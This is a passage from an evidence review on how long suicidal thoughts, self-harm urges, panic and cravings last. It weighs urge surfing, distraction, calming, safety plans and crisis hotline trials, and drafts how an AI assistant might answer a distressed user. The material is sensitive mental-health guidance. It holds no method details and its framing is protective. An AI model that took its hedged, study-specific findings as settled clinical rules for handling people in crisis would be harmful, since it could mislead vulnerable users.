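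Even if people remembered perfectly, these interviews would not measure how long a crisis lasts, because they cover only the time before the person acted. A man who acted after eight minutes might have felt the same for another two minutes or another six hours if somebody had stopped him. The interviews also leave out people whose crisis passed before they acted, including those who felt better after calling a relative. The closest evidence comes from a study reported in ScienceBlog's *Attempted suicide often a snap decision fuelled by drugs, alcohol*, in which only 21% of participants still felt suicidal 12 hours after their attempt. By then, though, they had survived the attempt and perhaps received treatment, and both could have changed how they felt.

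The interviews are much better evidence about speed. Some people move from thought to act too quickly for a delayed reply or a slow transfer to reach them. Sixty-three of the 82 Innsbruck patients had some contact with another person between the first thought and the attempt, mostly by phone with a partner, relative or friend. That includes 29 of the 39 who acted within ten minutes. Some of those calls may have been arguments that made things worse, and only 16 of the 63 said they wished to die. Still, it seems quite likely that some people in this position would write to an assistant and have only minutes to read the answer.

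### Asking people while it happens

Researchers measure how long acute distress or an urge lasts by asking people about it several times a day on a phone or similar device. With this method, called momentary assessment, people only have to say how they feel now or remember the last few hours.

Nock, Prinstein and Sterba (2009), in *Revealing the Form and Function of Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors*, gave handheld computers to 30 people aged 12 to 19, all with recent thoughts of injuring themselves. For two weeks the devices beeped twice a day, and participants also made an entry when they noticed a self-destructive thought. They estimated how long each thought had lasted:

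| How long the thought lasted | Suicidal thoughts | Thoughts of self-injury without suicidal intent, not acted on | The same, acted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to a minute | 11.5% | 25.8% | 36.9% |
| 1 to 30 minutes | 46.2% | 39.2% | 40.8% |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 15.4% | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 15.4% | 12.5% | 7.8% |
| More than 5 hours | 11.5% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

Nearly three-quarters of the suicidal thoughts were over within an hour, but there were only 26 of them, from ten people. The figures for self-injury are based on several hundred reports. Thoughts that led to self-injury were shorter than those that didn't, and Nock and colleagues suggest that the act itself may have ended them. If so, the last column, like the hospital interviews, reflects how soon people acted as much as how soon the urge would have faded.

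Surveys sent twice a day are too infrequent to track a suicidal thought that comes and goes in half an hour. Daniel Coppersmith, a psychologist at Harvard, told Medical Xpress (2023) that earlier participants had described short intervals but that the researchers "weren't collecting data within those time windows". For *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023), Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues collected data at shorter intervals. Over 42 days, 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts completed 20,255 surveys. Five times a day, at least 90 minutes apart, an app prompted them to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they wanted to end their lives at that moment and how strongly they intended to. On up to four days a week, it also prompted them every ten minutes for an hour.

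Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average, but the estimate depended heavily on how far apart the app's surveys were. Severe desire (a rating of 8 or more) seemed to last 9.5 hours when Coppersmith and colleagues used only the widely spaced surveys, and 1.4 hours when they used only the closely spaced ones.

Coppersmith and colleagues conclude that widely spaced surveys can make suicidal thinking seem to change more slowly than it does. For example, a woman might rate her suicidal desire as 9, once at noon and again at 4 p.m. With no ratings in between, this looks like one severe state lasting at least four hours. Ratings every ten minutes might have shown a fairly calm hour after lunch, separating two shorter states.

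The shorter figure, 1.4 hours, also has weaknesses. It counts a drop from 8 to 7 as leaving the severe state, though a person at 7 is still not well. Some of those drops are probably noise, since someone who feels no different may answer 8 and then 7 ten minutes later. Each burst of questions lasted only an hour, so the figure is a statistical model's estimate and exceeds the longest period of close observation. With all the surveys combined, Coppersmith and colleagues estimated that severe desire lasts about three hours.

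They could time some episodes more directly, in participants who rarely had such feelings. The median episode of desire lasted 1.2 hours and the median episode of intent 49 minutes. These are upper limits, because a person may have recovered before the next survey. But the figures leave out episodes that ran overnight, which are the most like Jo's.

Intent faded faster than desire. A person's intent at one moment helped predict their intent for only two or three hours, while desire still helped predict desire about 20 hours later. By five in the morning, Jo might no longer feel in danger of acting, but at dinner the next day she might still wish she had not woken up. An assistant or a friend who asked only whether she felt safe now could miss that wish.

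Coppersmith and colleagues did not record suicidal behaviour, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how these rapid changes relate to it. They recruited volunteers through online advertisements. Half of the volunteers had had suicidal thoughts on at least 1,825 days of their lives, so people in their first crisis may be different.

Urges to self-injure can also shift quickly. Kiekens, Claes and colleagues (2024), in *The Short-Term Course of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Among Individuals Seeking Psychiatric Treatment*, followed 125 patients in Belgium for 28 days, surveying them six times a day. They did not time individual urges, but when two surveys came less than two hours apart, the strength of the urge had changed substantially, by that person's own standards, in 22% of cases. Most pairs of surveys showed no such change.

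### What a ten-minute pause would do

Suppose that Jo's night got worse and she entered a severe state as Coppersmith and colleagues define it. Suppose also that her chance of leaving it is constant, so that someone who has been in the state for two hours is exactly as likely to leave in the next ten minutes as someone who has just entered it. The share of people still in the state after a time *t* is then e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean duration. The three estimates of severe desire give these results:

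| Mean duration | Still in it after 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 6 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 hours (closely spaced surveys) | 89% | 49% | 12% | 1% |
| 2.97 hours (all surveys) | 95% | 71% | 36% | 13% |
| 9.5 hours (widely spaced surveys) | 98% | 90% | 73% | 53% |

Even on the shortest estimate, only about one person in nine would have left the state by the end of a ten-minute pause. For nine in ten to have left, the pause would have to last more than three hours on the shortest estimate and about 22 hours on the longest.

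The choice of estimate matters more when the wait is until morning. If Jo entered the state at 2 a.m. and the mean is 1.4 hours, she will almost certainly have left it by 8 a.m. If the mean is 9.5 hours, she is slightly more likely than not to still be in it.

The assumption that people leave the state at a constant rate is probably wrong. Coppersmith and colleagues used a model that allows for the gaps between surveys, so if the rate were constant, both sets of surveys should have given roughly the same mean duration. Instead, the two means differed almost sevenfold. Noise in the ratings may account for some of that difference. People may also have brief flare-ups on top of a low mood that changes slowly.

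If some severe states were brief flare-ups, a short pause would outlast the state for more people than the table suggests, but the rest would on average have longer to wait for it to end. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all severe states last 10 minutes on average and the other half 158 minutes, which keeps the overall mean at 1.4 hours. About 65% of people would then still be in the state after ten minutes, instead of 89%, and 16% after three hours, instead of 12%.

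Even then, if an assistant withheld its replies for ten minutes, most people would still be in the same state when it resumed. Nearly half of the Innsbruck patients went from first thought to suicide attempt within that time. This is a nearly decisive argument against pausing replies where there is any danger of suicide.

But putting off the act for ten minutes is worthwhile no matter how the person feels at the end, and they can then put it off for another ten. Whiteside's line about getting through the next 10 minutes fits these numbers well if the helper expects to repeat it. On the 1.4-hour estimate, about half of people would need six rounds or more. The table also covers only the effect of time alone. Good company may shorten the state, and going over the injury again may lengthen it.

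### Panic, anger and craving

These figures are about suicidal thoughts and self-injury, and a short pause may suit some other states better, most clearly panic. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, defines a panic attack as an abrupt surge of fear or discomfort that peaks within minutes, and most attacks subside well within an hour. If the man with the healthy heart agrees to wait ten minutes before asking again, he has a fair chance of noticing the fear start to drop by itself. He would learn much less from the same wait if he had a low-level worry that lasted all day.

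Programmes for people giving up alcohol or drugs often teach that a craving peaks and fades within about half an hour. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the sight of a bottle can revive a craving, and someone eight months sober may have several in one evening, in which case a single half-hour wait would not be enough.

Anger is harder to time, because the agitation and the grievance can fade at different speeds. The humiliated employee may stop shaking within the hour and still want to resign the next morning, or a new message from her boss may upset her again. Anger can also accompany a risk of self-harm. Among the young people Nock and colleagues followed, a thought of self-injury was more likely to lead to self-injury when the person felt angry with themselves or with someone else. In Houston, among people who had attempted suicide, those who had been in a physical fight in the past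 year had about three times the odds of having acted within five minutes of deciding. Neither finding shows how long anger lasts or what it caused, but an assistant that assumed every furious user just needed to cool off would miss some people in danger.

### When the state comes back

People who leave a severe state may soon return to it. In estimates from Coppersmith's closely spaced surveys, someone with a moderate desire to die had a 29% chance of being in the severe state an hour later. Kiekens and colleagues recorded a strong urge to self-injure in about 18 surveys per patient over the month, though the count ranged from none to 135. In *Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India*, 14 patients reported suicidal thoughts 521 times over roughly 11 months.

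Some people keep having suicidal thoughts for days. *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital* followed 36 people for ten days. They reported suicidal thoughts in 49% of surveys, and the average intensity did not fall. Eight of the 36 reported none, so the others had them in more than half of their surveys on average, if everyone answered about equally often. It is still reasonable to tell such a person "this will pass" about their worst hours, but it could easily be false about the whole week.

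Wichelhaus, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, sent ten surveys a day for a week to 91 people starting psychotherapy in Germany. When people felt trapped in their own thoughts and feelings, their suicidal thoughts tended to be slightly stronger at the next survey, 30 to 120 minutes later. Feeling trapped by circumstances predicted stronger thoughts only at surveys after that one. The effects were small, the study excluded anyone in an acute suicidal crisis, and an association over time doesn't prove a cause. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that an hour alone with her thoughts would be neutral for Jo.

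*Real-Time Monitoring of Non-linear Suicidal Dynamics* describes one patient whose crisis passed and returned. On the 87th day of monitoring she decided to attempt suicide, but changed her plans when she realised it was her husband's birthday. She held off for the next few days, most likely with the help of good social contacts. Then the sleeplessness, the rumination and the feeling of being unable to manage the future came back, and on day 91 she made an attempt. Other people could have helped her during those four days if they had known she needed it.

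The time of day when acute distress or an urge returns may be partly predictable. Kiekens and colleagues found that self-injury was most frequent between 9 and 11 p.m. In Houston, Simon and colleagues found that 32% of suicide attempts made between evening and early morning came less than five minutes after the decision, compared with 15% of daytime attempts. The difference was no longer clear after they adjusted for other factors. Someone who helps Jo through one night would do well to ask who will be around the next night.

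## What helps a person through the worst minutes

Most people in a severe state will still be in it after ten minutes, so what they do in that time matters a lot. Clinicians teach some techniques meant to weaken the feeling, and others meant mainly to stop the person acting on it. The evidence for the second kind is somewhat better. In two randomised trials, one with student smokers and one with people leaving jail, people taught these techniques acted on their urges or suicidal thoughts less often than the comparison group, although those urges or thoughts were about as strong.

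### Riding out an urge

The psychologist Alan Marlatt taught people with addictions to "surf" their urges. Urge surfing means observing an urge as it rises and falls without acting on it, much as a surfer stays on a wave without trying to stop it. The man who is eight months sober might do it like this:

1. He names what is happening. This is an urge to drink, which is different from a decision to drink.
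2. He looks for the urge in his body and finds a dry mouth, a tight jaw and restless legs.
3. He watches those sensations for a few minutes, using his breathing to steady his attention, and notices whether they grow, fade or move.
4. When his mind offers a reason to go to the shop, he notices that too. He doesn't argue with it, and goes back to the sensations.
5. He carries on until the urge drops. If it returns, he starts again.

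He hopes that the urge will fall without his trying to get rid of it, as long as he doesn't feed it, and that seeing this happen will make the next one less frightening.

Bowen and Marlatt (2009), in *Surfing the urge*, tested a brief version of urge surfing on 123 student smokers who wanted to change their smoking but weren't in a programme to quit. They exposed all the students to cues that make smokers want a cigarette, and gave a randomly chosen group instructions in the technique. The instructions didn't significantly change the strength of the urges, but the students who received them smoked significantly fewer cigarettes over the next seven days. The technique may have changed how they responded to an urge rather than the urge itself. But the other students got no instructions, so perhaps any technique would have helped.

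Researchers randomly assigned 61 older smokers either to a mindfulness strategy similar to urge surfing or to suppression, which means pushing the craving out of mind. A week later, both groups reported smoking less and feeling more able to cope with urges, but only the mindfulness group also reported better mood and fewer symptoms of depression. Because everyone was assigned a strategy, we can't tell how much of the fall in smoking came from the strategies and how much from joining a smoking study.

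In *A Smartphone-Delivered Ecological Momentary Intervention for Problem Gambling*, Hawker, Merkouris and colleagues (2021) gave people who wanted help with gambling an app with 12 short tips and exercises, including urge surfing. On average, cravings were 5.4% weaker just after an exercise than just before it, and 10.5% weaker when the app had recommended the exercise because the person reported a craving. These are modest falls, and cravings would probably have weakened somewhat anyway, since they fade with time. The study had no comparison group to account for this. Of the 36 people who started, only 22 finished.

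When participants reported a craving and the app suggested an exercise, they did one within the hour only 13 times out of 87. They used the exercises far more often on their own initiative. They rated a tip called "Delay and Distract" the most helpful of the 12, ahead of urge surfing. One participant asked for a live chat so that somebody could message back in the moment. A person who has already opened a conversation with an assistant may be easier to help than one who gets a notification, though the study didn't test that.

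The results on smoking only partly apply to self-harm. They make it plausible that someone can feel an urge at full strength and still act on it less often. But smoking less often is progress for a smoker, whereas someone with suicidal urges may not survive acting on them once. The students also weren't in crisis when they learned the technique. Watching one's own sensations takes steady attention, which is hard to manage in a state of high arousal. It could even make things worse for people who feel trapped in their own thoughts, a feeling that Wichelhaus and colleagues linked to slightly stronger suicidal thoughts soon afterwards.

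Trials on self-harm have mostly tested whole courses of treatment. *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents* (2025) pooled three trials of DBT, in which the share of adolescents who harmed themselves was 12 percentage points lower with DBT than without it. In two trials of an online therapy that teaches adolescents to regulate their emotions, the difference was 20 points, but the evidence was weaker. DBT therapists teach clients to ride out urges, but they also teach much else over many weeks, so these trials can't show what urge surfing would do for a person who first hears of it during a crisis.

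### Distraction or rethinking

Jo could also try to change the feeling itself, either by distracting herself with neutral thoughts or by rethinking the situation, which psychologists call reappraisal. For example, she might tell herself that the relationship ended because they wanted different lives and not because nobody could love her.

Sheppes and Levin (2013), in *Emotion regulation choice*, explain why the choice between distraction and rethinking might depend on how strong the feeling is. Distraction works early, by keeping the upsetting material from getting much attention. Rethinking comes later, when the feeling has already grown stronger, and takes more mental effort because the new interpretation has to compete with the original one. Distraction should therefore be easier when the feeling is intense, but it leaves the person without having come to terms with what upset them.

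In experiments, people saw unpleasant pictures or received unpredictable electric stimulation, and chose how to cope. They mostly chose rethinking when the experience was mild and distraction when it was intense, and kept to these preferences even when offered good money to switch. As the pictures got worse, people choosing between two distractions more often picked the harder one (subtracting sevens rather than twos), apparently because it took their minds off the pictures more completely. *Flexible emotion regulatory selection when coping with COVID-19-related threats during quarantine* found the same shift towards distraction in 65 of 75 people who read sentences about the pandemic. But in *Depletion Effects Reduce the Preference for Distraction*, people facing intense situations chose distraction 46% of the time and rethinking 38%, not a significant difference.

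People don't always choose what works best, however. Vered, Haim-Nachum and Levy-Gigi (2021), in *Acting against your own interests*, first confirmed the usual preferences in one group of students, then told 50 others which strategy to use. Compared with just looking at the pictures, rethinking lowered distress by about 1.5 points on a nine-point scale and distraction by about 1.3. Rethinking worked better than distraction for both mild and intense pictures. (One passage in the paper labels the same averages as the distress that remained, which would reverse the result, but the spread of the numbers fits a reduction in distress much better.) In an experiment described in *Distraction and Expressive Suppression Strategies*, however, distraction lowered both reported arousal and a measure of brain activity more than rethinking did when the pictures were intense.

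The evidence doesn't establish which strategy is better at high arousal. In Vered and colleagues' experiment, the difference between the two was small compared with the gain from using either, so Jo probably doesn't need to worry much about picking the right one. All of this evidence comes from people reacting to pictures or sentences they could soon forget. The students Vered and colleagues tested had no psychiatric diagnosis and saw each picture for a few seconds.

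Distraction is practical for Jo because she can do it while upset. Four hours after a break-up, it is hard to think of a kinder way to interpret it, and a bad interpretation will sound like a platitude. An assistant could suggest an interpretation, and Sheppes and Levin report that people chose rethinking more often when the experimenters gave them concrete suggestions. But the assistant has heard only Jo's side for a few minutes. It would do better to help her distract herself tonight and leave the meaning of the break-up until morning.

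She will need to think about it at some point, because she will be reminded of him for months. People in the experiments seem to have understood this, since those who expected to see the same picture again were more willing to rethink it. *Coping Strategies and Suicidality*, a survey of Chinese university students, found that those who tended to cope by distracting themselves or venting were slightly more likely to be suicidal, even after allowing for depression, anxiety and stress. These habits might do harm, or students in more pain might just have had more to escape from.

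### Calming down, venting and telling it again

Calming activities, such as slow breathing and meditation, can reduce anger, although the folk remedy is to let it out. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants to compare calming activities with ones that raise the heart rate, such as running or hitting a punchbag. Calming activities had an effect of −0.63 standard deviations (*g*), where negative numbers mean less anger and aggression. This means that the average person who did a calming activity ended up less angry than roughly 74% of the comparison group.

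| Activity | Effect (*g*) | Clearly different from zero? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calming, all studies | −0.63 | Yes |
| Calming, led by a digital device | −0.40 | Yes |
| Calming, after a provocation | −0.22 | No |
| Arousing, all studies | −0.02 | No |
| Punching or kicking an object | −0.13 | No |
| Jogging | +0.71 | Yes (more anger) |

The overall result favours breathing exercises over hitting a punchbag, but the third row is the most relevant to acute distress. It covers studies in which somebody had made the participants angry, usually by insulting their work. The effect of calming activities in those studies was about a third of the size and narrowly missed statistical significance. Kjærvik and Bushman write that calming worked "even when participants were provoked", which is more than that figure supports. The row includes only 18 results, so the true effect could be anything from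 zero to quite useful.

Many of the other studies tested training rather than help in the moment. On average the calming programmes ran for about eight weeks, in sessions of more than an hour and a half. The measured reduction in anger was also much larger when participants rated their own anger (−0.68) than when someone else rated it (−0.10, not clearly different from zero). The humiliated employee should still try slow breathing before she writes her resignation, since it takes little effort and might calm her down, but the evidence would support it better if she had practised for two months beforehand. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest that counting to ten or a hundred before responding might be enough, because it gives arousal time to fade, but they report no separate result for counting.

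The activities in the review that came closest to venting were things like yelling, kicking and smashing objects, which are rather different from typing an account of a break-up to a sympathetic listener, so the review doesn't show that an assistant shouldn't let people vent. The case against a long retelling is more indirect. *Emotional regulation strategies in daily life* found that the more intense people's emotions were, the more likely they were to ruminate, or go over the same upsetting material repeatedly. Sheppes and Levin describe rumination as magnifying an emotion and then elaborating on it, and suggest that it may be related to depression. If they are right, an assistant that ends every reply by asking Jo what he said next would encourage her to ruminate when she is already inclined to.

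The first telling is different because the assistant has to learn what happened and whether Jo is in danger, and she may have told nobody else. But it can still invite her to continue, as Judd and colleagues want, without inviting her to repeat the injury. Once it has the outline, it can ask what her body is doing now, whether she has eaten, or who will be awake at six. If she then brings up something new, such as that he frightened her, it should talk about that with her. No published trial appears to have compared these two kinds of invitation in a crisis, and one would be fairly cheap to run.

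### Plans made before the crisis

People in acute distress are bad at remembering what has helped them before, as Whiteside points out. A safety plan deals with this by having them write it down earlier. The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown designed the plan as a list of steps to take in order when a crisis begins, and *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* describes its usual parts. If Jo had one, it might read:

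1. Warning signs: pacing, and rereading old messages.
2. Things she can do alone: a shower, or a comedy she knows by heart.
3. People and places that take her mind off it: her sister's flat.
4. People she can ask for help: her closest friend.
5. Professionals: her doctor, a crisis line, the emergency services.
6. Making her surroundings safer, by putting anything she might use to hurt herself out of reach.

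She would move on whenever a step didn't help, and go straight to the fifth if she was in immediate danger.

The second step is mostly distraction and calming. *An Empirically Based, Recovery-Orientated Framework for Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention* found that people listed stand-up comedy, baking, a scented candle, a weighted blanket and dancing. In *Youth Codesign of a Mobile Phone App*, young people helping to design an app for depression and self-harm all wanted absorbing distractions they could use in the moment.

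The plan puts the person's own coping ahead of contacting other people, but this is a weak argument against handover, because half of the plan is about reaching others and a clinician normally helps to write it. The order makes sense at 2 a.m., when Jo can do the second step immediately but her friend is asleep.

In the best-known study of safety plans, published in 2018, Stanley and colleagues enrolled 1,640 adults who had come to one of nine Veterans Administration emergency departments in a suicidal crisis and did not need to stay in hospital (Psychiatric News, 2018). Staff at five departments helped patients write a safety plan and phoned them in the following weeks, while the other four gave their usual care. Over six months, 3.03% of patients at the five departments reported suicidal behaviour, against 5.29% at the other four (Hoffman, 2018). If the plans and calls caused the whole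 difference, they prevented suicidal behaviour in about one patient in 44.

They may not have caused all of it. Nobody assigned the patients at random, so the two groups of hospitals could have differed in their patients, staff or nearby services. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* mistakenly calls the study a randomised trial. The calls were a form of scheduled contact, help that comes at set times whether or not the person asks, and they may have done more good than the written plan. The calls may also have mattered more than the plan in a trial of nearly 1,400 emergency patients described by Brown University (2017). Those who received extra screening, guidance on safety planning and regular calls had a 20% lower relative risk of a new attempt.

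In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with people in two US jails who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act. They followed 655 of them for a year after release. One group wrote a safety plan with a clinician, who later phoned them two or three times on average. The other group received somewhat improved standard care. The safety plan group made 55% fewer suicide attempts and had 42% fewer suicide events, a broader count that adds preparations and hospital stays.

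That is a large effect, but it came almost entirely from people who had many attempts or events. Just over half of each group had at least one event during the year, and the first one came no later in the plan group. Twelve people in the plan group had ten or more events, compared with 27 in the other group. Suicidal thoughts were not significantly less severe in the plan group. The plan may have helped people who were often in crisis get through more of their crises without acting, which is roughly what its designers intended. Weinstock and colleagues couldn't confirm this, because the two groups reported similar confidence in using strategies like those on the plan.

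Quinlivan and colleagues (2025), in *Psychosocial interventions for self-harm and suicide prevention in liaison psychiatry*, examined 23 reviews of treatments for people who come to hospital after self-harm or in a suicidal state. Of the brief treatments, those that combined safety planning with follow-up were most consistently linked to fewer attempts. None of the reviews had high-certainty evidence, and results for remote-only contact were mixed. The evidence therefore favours a plan made with a person who later gets back in touch, and much less of it bears on a plan made alone with an app.

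A smaller version of the idea is the if-then plan, which ties one situation to one response so that the situation brings the response to mind. O'Connor, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *A brief psychological intervention to reduce repetition of self-harm*, tested it on 518 patients in an Edinburgh hospital who had just attempted suicide and had harmed themselves before. Half received a sheet listing situations that might tempt them to self-harm in one column and alternatives in the other, and drew lines between them. For example, a patient could link wanting relief from a terrible state of mind to thinking about the effect on other people. Within six months, 26% of this group had returned to hospital with self-harm, compared with 28% of the others, so the sheet made no clear difference.

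O'Connor and colleagues then did an unplanned subgroup analysis. Among patients who had been admitted for self-harm in the previous ten years, those who filled in the sheet had a 55% lower rate of repeat visits than those without it. Among patients with no such admission, the sheet may have done harm, though that result could easily be due to chance. Both findings need repeating before anyone relies on them.

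Timing may be part of the problem. Eleven patients never completed the sheet in hospital, usually because they were too tired or upset. *Acceptability of a Chinese version of volitional help sheet* reports interviews with 14 people who had come to hospital after self-harm. Some of them said that a similar sheet was no use during the crisis or stirred up bad feelings. An assistant that took Jo through a six-part form at 2 a.m. would make the same mistake. It could help her write one line that night and suggest writing the rest that week with her doctor or her friend.

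An AI assistant should not ask a person in acute distress to promise not to hurt themselves. Doctors used to ask patients for such promises, often in writing. The review *Safety Planning* found no evidence that these promises reduce suicidal behaviour. It warns that they may lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician.

### How an assistant might answer Jo

Suppose Jo writes that he has left, that she is about to send him what she has written, and that it would be easier not to wake up. The assistant replies within seconds. Over the next few minutes she tells it that the thoughts of suicide come and go, that she has no plan and doesn't mean to act on them, and that her hands are shaking. The assistant's lines are given below in order, with the evidence for each.

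| What the assistant writes | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm so sorry. Six years, and it only ended tonight. When you say it would be easier not to wake up, are you thinking about suicide?" | Good evidence that clinicians who ask don't plant the idea. Less is known about programs that ask. |
| "Thank you for telling me. You can contact a crisis line now without being sure you qualify, and I'll keep answering either way." | Judgement, shared by most of the clinicians who have written about this. |
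| "Is there anything near you that would be safer out of reach tonight?" | A step in the safety plan. The evidence is for whole plans with follow-up calls. |
| "Let's leave the message to him unsent for ten minutes. Then we can decide about the next ten." | Reasoning from how long such states last, plus the ratings that Hawker and colleagues collected from gamblers. No direct trial. |
| "While we wait, try breathing out slowly for a couple of minutes." | Kjærvik and Bushman found that relaxation lowers anger, but calming activities had a smaller and uncertain effect just after a provocation. |
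| "Now count back from 300 in sevens, or put on a show you know by heart." | Laboratory studies of distraction, with mixed results on whether it beats rethinking. |
| "Is the pull to send it stronger, weaker or the same? It doesn't have to go away for you to leave it unsent." | Urge surfing, tested mainly on smokers. |
| "If you find yourself about to press send, then text your friend first. Shall we write that text now?" | An if-then plan, which had no overall effect in the trial by O'Connor and colleagues. Turning to a friend is also a step in the safety plan. |

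If Jo refuses to count in sevens, the assistant should try something else rather than insist. If she shows any sign that she means to act on the thoughts, it should stop the exercises and start handing her over to human help.

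## Trials of crisis help offered at any hour

Health services offered patients 24-hour phone access to a clinician long before AI assistants existed. In a few cases researchers assigned the offer at random, and those trials are the nearest thing to a randomised test of constant availability. Most of them enrolled people who had just been treated in hospital for self-harm, because enough of that group harm themselves again within a year for researchers to detect a difference. Jo isn't in that group, so the results apply to her only loosely.

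### A psychiatrist's number on a card

Between November 1994 and July 1996, researchers in Britain recruited 827 patients in hospital after self-harm. Once staff had planned each patient's usual treatment, the researchers randomly chose 417 to also receive a card that let them phone an on-call psychiatrist at any hour for up to six months. The other 410 got no card. The researchers then used a hospital register to identify who came back with self-harm within a year.

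| Patients | Came back, with card | Came back, without card | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 21.6% | 18.8% | 1.19 (0.85 to 1.67) |
| Those with earlier self-harm | 30.9% | 22.5% | 1.54 (0.98 to 2.42) |
| Those with a first episode | 13.6% | 15.0% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.52) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people with the card had more repeats, and the interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. All three intervals include 1, so the card may have made no difference to anyone. The second row is still concerning because its interval only just includes 1 and extends to a large harm.

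Only 70 people called, about 17% of those with a card, and most of them called once. The callers had nearly five times the odds of harming themselves again compared with those who never called. The published figures work out to about 34 of the 70 callers and 56 of the 347 non-callers harming themselves again.

The researchers offered two explanations. Callers may have been the people who were already having suicidal thoughts, so that the call was a sign of danger and not its cause. Or the call may have left some of them feeling rejected. On-call junior doctors took the calls, and the researchers thought people in crisis might need more skilled handling. The first explanation probably accounts for most of the gap, since people tend to phone a psychiatrist at night because they are in trouble. But it can't explain why the card group as a whole did no better, because the cards were assigned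 at random. The trial's figures can't confirm or rule out that the calls left some people feeling rejected and so did harm.

The researchers also had no record of how many patients kept the card, or how many rang but never got past the hospital switchboard. They tested offering patients a conversation, and most patients never had one.

### How many people such a trial needs

Suppose that 20% of patients would normally harm themselves again within a year, and that round-the-clock access cuts this to 16%. That would spare one patient in 25, which is well worth having for the price of a card. The number of people needed in each group to detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is roughly:

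*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of passing it if the effect is real. With 20% and 16%, the square bracket is 0.16 + 0.1344 = 0.2944. Dividing by 0.04² gives 184, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 1,440 people per group.

The crisis card trial had about 410 patients per group. If the card had cut repeat self-harm from 20% to 16%, a trial of that size would have had about a one in three chance of detecting the difference. For a positive result to be reasonably certain, the card would have had to cut repeat self-harm to about 13%. The card's possible effect was also limited because few patients called. A fall of four percentage points among 417 patients means about 17 fewer people harming themselves. Unless simply carrying the card did some good,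 the calls would have had to prevent repeat self-harm in one in four of those who called.

Although the trial's numbers were small, its results are hard to reconcile with a true fall of four percentage points with the card. Once a trial is over, its confidence interval is more informative than its power, and the lower limit of this one (an odds ratio of 0.85) corresponds to a fall from 18.8% to about 16.4%. A small benefit, no effect and a substantial harm all remain possible.

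### First attempts and later ones

French researchers ran a bigger trial, AlgoS, with 1,040 adults who had come to one of 23 emergency departments and crisis centres after a suicide attempt. Half received usual care alone. The other half received extra help that depended on their history. People who had made their first attempt got a card with a free number they could call at any hour. People who had attempted before got a call from a psychologist 10 to 21 days later. If the psychologist couldn't reach them, or found them in crisis or not keeping to their treatment, they also got four postcards over the next few months.

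Within six months, 12.8% of the people offered extra help had attempted suicide again, compared with 17.2% of the others. The difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.056). By the formula above, a trial would need about 1,030 people per group to detect a difference of that size reliably, roughly twice as many as AlgoS had.

Messiah, Notredame and colleagues (2019), in *Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm*, separated the results by whether people had attempted suicide before. Among first-time attempters, 6.2% of those given a card attempted again within six months, compared with 13.3% of those without one. The rate remained lower in the card group after 13 to 14 months (9.8% against 19.5%). Among people with earlier attempts, the phone calls and postcards made no clear difference, and the rate at 13 to 14 months was 28.3% in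 both groups.

It would be remarkable if a cheap card halved attempts, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. If a trial is divided into enough groups, one will eventually do well by chance, and AlgoS was too small to test its parts separately. In the result's favour, the designers had assumed beforehand that cards would suit first-time attempters best. They based this partly on the British trial, where the card looked mildly promising for first episodes at six months, though most of that promise had gone by 12 months.

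Messiah and colleagues also excluded 15 people who turned out to be ineligible because they had made too many previous suicide attempts. Thirteen of the 15 were in the group offered extra help. Removing high-risk people mainly from one group tends to make that group's results look better.

Another 18 people received a card because staff mistook them for first-time attempters. Six of them attempted suicide again within six months. Messiah and colleagues compare that 33% with 13% among repeat attempters who had answered the psychologist's call, were keeping to treatment and were not in crisis. Because those were the patients doing best, the comparison is weak evidence that the card is dangerous for people with previous attempts. At the 21% rate for repeat attempters in usual care, nearly four of the 18 would have attempted again without the card, and the difference of about two could easily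 be chance.

The 18 matter more for the first-timers' result. A busy emergency department handing out cards would make the same mistake, so a fair test of the policy should count them. With them included, about 8.2% of the people given a card attempted suicide again within six months, and the difference from 13.3% is no longer statistically significant. This check is rough because nobody can identify the usual-care patients about whom staff would have made the same mistake. Messiah and colleagues call their own results optimistic and accept that some readers will want more research before hospitals adopt the card widely.

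### Trained psychologists on the line

The card may have failed in Britain because of who answered. *The impact of a telephone hotline on suicide attempts and self-injurious behaviors* (Buronfosse, Robin and colleagues, 2024) tested a hotline answered by seven clinical psychologists trained in DBT. The 315 patients all had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions, impulsive acts and often repeated self-harm. About half of them, chosen at random, could ring the psychologists at any hour for a year, and were told to do so as soon as they felt tension that might lead to self-harm.

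Patients with the line made an average of 0.41 suicide attempts over the year, compared with 1.18 for those without it. The share who made at least one attempt was almost the same, at 28.9% with the line and 30.6% without it. The averages differed mainly because patients without the line who attempted suicide made more attempts each. Among the patients whom Buronfosse and colleagues managed to follow, 28 people with the line made 40 attempts, or about 1.4 each, while 26 people without it made 100, or about 3.8 each.

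The line may therefore have done little to prevent a patient's first attempt of the year but a lot to prevent later ones. Buronfosse and colleagues think patients had to call once before they could benefit from the line. This is plausible, since calling a stranger at 3 a.m. is easier if the last call went well.

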